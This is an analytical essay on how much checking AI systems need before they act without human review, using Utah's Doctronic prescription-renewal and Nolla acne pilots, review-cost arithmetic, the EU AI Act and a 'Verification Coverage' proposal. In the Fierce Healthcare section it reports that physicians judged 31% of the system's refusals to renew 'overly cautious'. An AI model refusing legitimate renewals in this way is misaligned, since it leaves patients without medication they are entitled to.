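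The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the procedure for renewing a prescription through Doctronic's system. A patient proves her identity, photographs her pill bottle and answers questions about side effects, other drugs and recent illnesses. The system also checks Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records. If it finds a more recent prescription with a different dose, a physician takes over the case. The system may not start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

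Surescripts is an attested record because Doctronic's system doesn't write the prescriptions it finds there. The answers about side effects come only from the patient. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) considered whether the pilot should require access to her health record, which could reveal something she forgot to mention.

The original agreement had three phases:

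| Phase | Who it covers | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 patients | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

A judge model also reviews every interaction. Phase two saves little physician time, because physicians still read every case. Patients get their drugs sooner, and the state learns how the system performs when nobody can stop a mistake in advance.

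The state has since tightened the first step. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a group of medications now moves to phase two only after 250 prescriptions within that group, and the state still has to approve the move. This change provides better evidence about each group. If anticoagulants, which can cause dangerous bleeding, had made up 4% of the first 250 prescriptions, physicians would have seen only ten of them, and even ten flawless renewals can't rule out an error rate of 25%. After 250 flawless anticoagulant renewals, the state could claim a rate below about 1.2%. The original drug list has nine classes, so if these are the groups, the whole list needs at least 2,250 prescriptions instead of 250.

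### What the first results support

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases during the first five months. The reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the remaining cases, the physician asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the request. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate 97% of the time.

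Per 1,000 requests, the system recommended 720 renewals. The first physician agreed with about 655 of them, and neither physician approved about 22. The system's error rate was 9% if cases where the two physicians disagreed count as errors, and 3% if they don't.

Accepting a renewal if either physician approves it is a lenient rule. Suppose each physician independently misses 30% of bad renewals. The first approves 30% of the bad ones, and the second approves 30% of the rest, so 51% of bad renewals count as appropriate. If both had to approve, only 9% would. The second opinion is useful because some of the first physicians' requests for information were probably unnecessary, but the 97% is closer to an upper limit than to a best estimate.

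The physicians worked for Doctronic and relied on information the system had gathered. If the system failed to ask about a new drug, both physicians could approve a dangerous combination. The state has begun an independent review.

The system also often erred in the other direction. Physicians judged 31% of its decisions not to renew "overly cautious", or about 87 per 1,000 requests. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more. That may help patients, but the tuned system would approve cases that the old one escalated, so reviews of the old system would be weaker evidence about the new one. The state says it writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by escalating less, though a company that escalates less presumably pays for fewer physician hours.

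About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. In Doctronic's own analyses, disagreements between its system and the physicians posed minor-to-moderate risks at worst. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, which the state considered unlikely to harm ordinary users. Because a physician approved every renewal, these results reveal little about how the system would perform alone. The state had no robust evidence of benefit yet because it had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases.

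In an April letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that nobody had told it about the agreement in time and called for immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), saying that a physician was still approving every renewal. That is a good answer about phase one, but the board mainly worried about what would happen once physicians stopped doing so.

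Seven months after it began, the pilot was still in phase one. The state has removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. The agreement ran to October 2026, and the state must make a new decision to extend it.

### A shorter trial for acne creams

Utah's newer pilots have more numerical conditions. Since October 2026, a system from Nolla Health has diagnosed acne and prescribed creams and gels for it. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that a physician reviews prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance and for the next 400 in weekly batches. After that, a physician checks at least 10% each month.

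For pilots of this kind, the state's *Frequently Asked Questions* requires physicians and the system to agree in at least 95% of cases before review can take place after the system acts instead of before. The system must also have missed no "hard stops", which are fixed rules that exclude, for example, pregnant patients. Doctronic isn't subject to the 95% condition, but it would fail with 91% agreement or pass with 97%, depending on how disagreements are counted. Such a condition therefore means little until somebody specifies the counting method.

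The first stage of the acne pilot covers only 100 patients, even though diagnosing a condition and choosing a drug is harder to check than renewing a prescription. The most likely side effects of the creams are redness, dryness and peeling. Utah says it demands more evidence when a wrong answer would do more harm and when the harm is harder to undo. The pilot seems consistent with that policy, though its designers may have had other reasons for choosing 100 patients.

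### Why coding agents get more freedom

Only one of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed let its agent explore without constraints. That agent maintains computing infrastructure. It works in a *sandbox*, a test environment cut off from the live systems, and its changes must pass automated checks before they reach production.

Passing tests alone wouldn't justify this much freedom, since maintainers in METR's study would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written patches that passed. But a failed experiment in a sandbox harms nobody, and if a bad change gets through, developers can usually restore the previous version. The team also gets test results within minutes and can rerun the tests after every change.

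Prescription renewals lack most of these advantages. Nobody can test a drug on a copy of the patient first, and a physician has to read each case. A pharmacist can phone a patient who hasn't collected her tablets, but can't undo the effects of any she has already taken.

Some actions by coding agents are equally hard to reverse, such as deleting the only copy of a database or publishing a password. A team could let its agent rewrite thousands of lines of code, checked by a test suite, but require human approval for those two actions. The survey counted the steps between human interventions, which doesn't account for this difference in risk, since ten steps that only read files are safer than one that deletes them.

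### When reviewing first is worth the cost

A simple calculation shows how harm and reversibility combine with error rates. Let *b* be the share of bad outputs, *r* the share of those that a reviewer catches and *c* the cost of one review. Let *L* be the extra harm when a bad output goes out before anyone finds it, on average and in money. If the organisation can easily undo a mistake, *L* is small. Reviewing every output before release is worth the cost if:

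*b* × *r* × *L* > *c*

A reviewer who reads *n* outputs and finds nothing wrong has shown, with 95% confidence, that *b* × *r* is below about 3 / *n*. The organisation can therefore justify dropping the advance review once:

*n* > 3 × *L* / *c*

With a review that costs $10, the number of clean reviews depends heavily on the harm:

| Extra harm from one bad output | Clean reviews needed |
|---|---|
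| $100 | 30 |
| $5,000 | 1,500 |
| $1,000,000 | 300,000 |

By this calculation, Utah's 250 prescriptions per group would justify ending advance review only if all 250 had no errors and a bad renewal did less than about $830 of extra harm. A 250-prescription threshold may be reasonable for antihistamines but is probably too lenient for anticoagulants. The $10 figure is invented, and any dollar value for harm to a patient is disputable, but a single threshold for every group is hard to defend whatever figures are used.

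The second formula no longer includes the reviewer's skill, *r*, so its result can mislead. A reviewer who approves everything without reading will also produce a long clean record. Under the formula, the organisation should then drop her reviews, which is correct because they are worthless, but the outputs may be terrible. An organisation needs separate evidence that its reviewers catch errors, for example from tests with planted errors, before it treats a lack of reported errors as a reason to trust the system.

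Verifiability only partly determines how far a system should be trusted, because the harm its errors can cause also matters. A system that prescribes acne cream can deserve much more freedom than one that prescribes anticoagulants, even if both have the same error rate and the same reviewers. The greater the potential harm, the more precisely people need to know the error rate, and verifiability limits how precisely they can know it. For the actions at the bottom of the table, almost no one can complete 300,000 reviews of one unchanged version without an error. The practical choice is then to keep a person in charge or to reduce the potential harm, as teams do when they give an agent read-only access.

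### What the law assumes about checking

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, lending and medicine. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them, understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop them. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which developers must declare in the instructions for use. Article 72 requires developers to collect data on how a system performs throughout its life.

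An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

Each article depends on a different kind of check. Article 14 relies on human review, though it doesn't generally require a person to approve each output. Article 15 depends on someone being able to label outputs as right or wrong, because accuracy can't be measured without those labels. Article 72 depends on bad outcomes being discovered. None of them sets a maximum error rate or a number of reviews, so a developer could comply with all three and still know little about how often its system is wrong in a given hospital.

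US banking regulators took a similar approach to statistical models in 2011. In guidance known as SR 11-7, they asked banks to have models validated by people independent of the developers and to compare predictions with what later happened. A bank can make that comparison for loans it has made, but it can't see how the applicants it refused would have done, which was the lender's problem in the earlier example.

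### Verification Coverage

*The Open-Box Fallacy* argues that authorities should approve AI for one specific use at a time, because a model can do well on one task and badly on a similar one. It argues against delaying deployment until researchers can explain how a model works inside. In an experiment the paper cites, AI improved consultants' work on many tasks, but on one complex task beyond the AI's abilities, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to find a correct solution.

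The proposed measure, *Verification Coverage*, has six components. Each scores 1 if it is present and well enough documented for the use in question, and 0 if it isn't. Here is how Doctronic's pilot might fare under the published documents:

| Component | What it asks | Doctronic's pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Domain coverage | How much of the real use falls within what the authority approved? | Renewals only, from a published list of drugs |
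| Verifier strength | Can anyone check the outputs? | Physicians can, mostly from what the system gathered |
| Monitoring maturity | Would anyone notice failures and drift after release? | Monthly reports, with sampled review planned |
| Accountability clarity | Is a named party responsible? | The company, and a physician on each prescription |
| Contestability | Can affected people get reasons and appeal? | Patients can ask for a physician at any time |
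| Revocation readiness | Are there triggers, set in advance, for restricting or stopping the use? | The state can stop it at any time, but the original safety protocol names no error rate that would trigger this |

With *v*₁ to *v*₆ for the six scores, the overall result is the lowest of them:

Verification Coverage = min(*v*₁, *v*₂, *v*₃, *v*₄, *v*₅, *v*₆)

A strict assessor might give the pilot five 1s and a 0 for revocation. The average would be 0.83, but the minimum is 0, so the authority would withhold approval until somebody set the triggers for revocation. Using the minimum seems right, since excellent monitoring doesn't help if nobody has to act on what it finds. The acne pilot is stronger on revocation. Regulators must receive a report of any severe adverse event within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to reviewing every prescription.

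The proposal's weakness is its loose standard for awarding a 1. A plan to read 5% of outputs and a plan to read all of them could both earn a 1 for monitoring. A more lenient assessor could give Doctronic's pilot a 1 for revocation, because the state can end it without giving a reason. The measure also has no separate component for how much harm a mistake would do, so the authority must decide how strict to be about dangerous uses. According to the paper, an anonymous conference submission, Verification Coverage is a set of necessary conditions and has not been validated as a single score. The six separate answers are probably more useful than the combined number.

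### Trusting professionals without checking their work

Patients let surgeons operate on them without being able to check the work. If that trust is reasonable, perhaps verification matters less for AI than it seems.

*The Open-Box Fallacy* answers that the surgeon is subject to checks. She has passed examinations, practised under supervision and is on a register. Colleagues and hospitals monitor her results, an injured patient can sue her, and a board can take away her licence. The patient relies on all of this. So the example shows that people can trust a surgeon without checking her themselves, but it doesn't show that checks are unnecessary. It also shows that society tolerates fairly weak checks on individual decisions when licensing, liability and a long record back them up.

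Utah's AI agreements resemble a narrow licence, since each covers one company and one task for up to 12 months, with at most two extensions. The phases resemble supervised practice. There is no common examination, because each company proposes its own benchmarks for the state to approve. Outside evaluators will also review new proposals.

Patients in Utah keep their right to sue, and companies must either carry insurance that covers the AI's mistakes or insure themselves. Every prescription carries a licensed physician's name. But under the agreement with Doctronic, the state's licensing division won't enforce several rules on professional conduct against a physician who only lends her name to a renewal and never deals with the patient. A physician's name is reassuring largely because she could lose her licence. If that risk is gone, the patient has to rely on the company's money and reputation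 instead.

Above all, AI systems lack long track records. A surgeon's record covers one person, who changes slowly, but a company can replace its model several times a year, and each new version may make different mistakes. A fault in a model also affects all its users at once, whereas a surgeon's blind spot affects only her own patients.

An AI system could still build a track record much faster than a person. Developers can run it on thousands of past cases before release, and Doctronic has promised to log every decision for later review. When it applied to Utah, the company cited more than 14 million chats with users and a study of 500 urgent-care visits in which its treatment plans matched the clinicians' in 99.2% of cases. The company's two founders were among the study's authors. The study provides some evidence, though for a different task from renewing prescriptions. The chats would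 add to that evidence only if someone had measured how often the advice was wrong.
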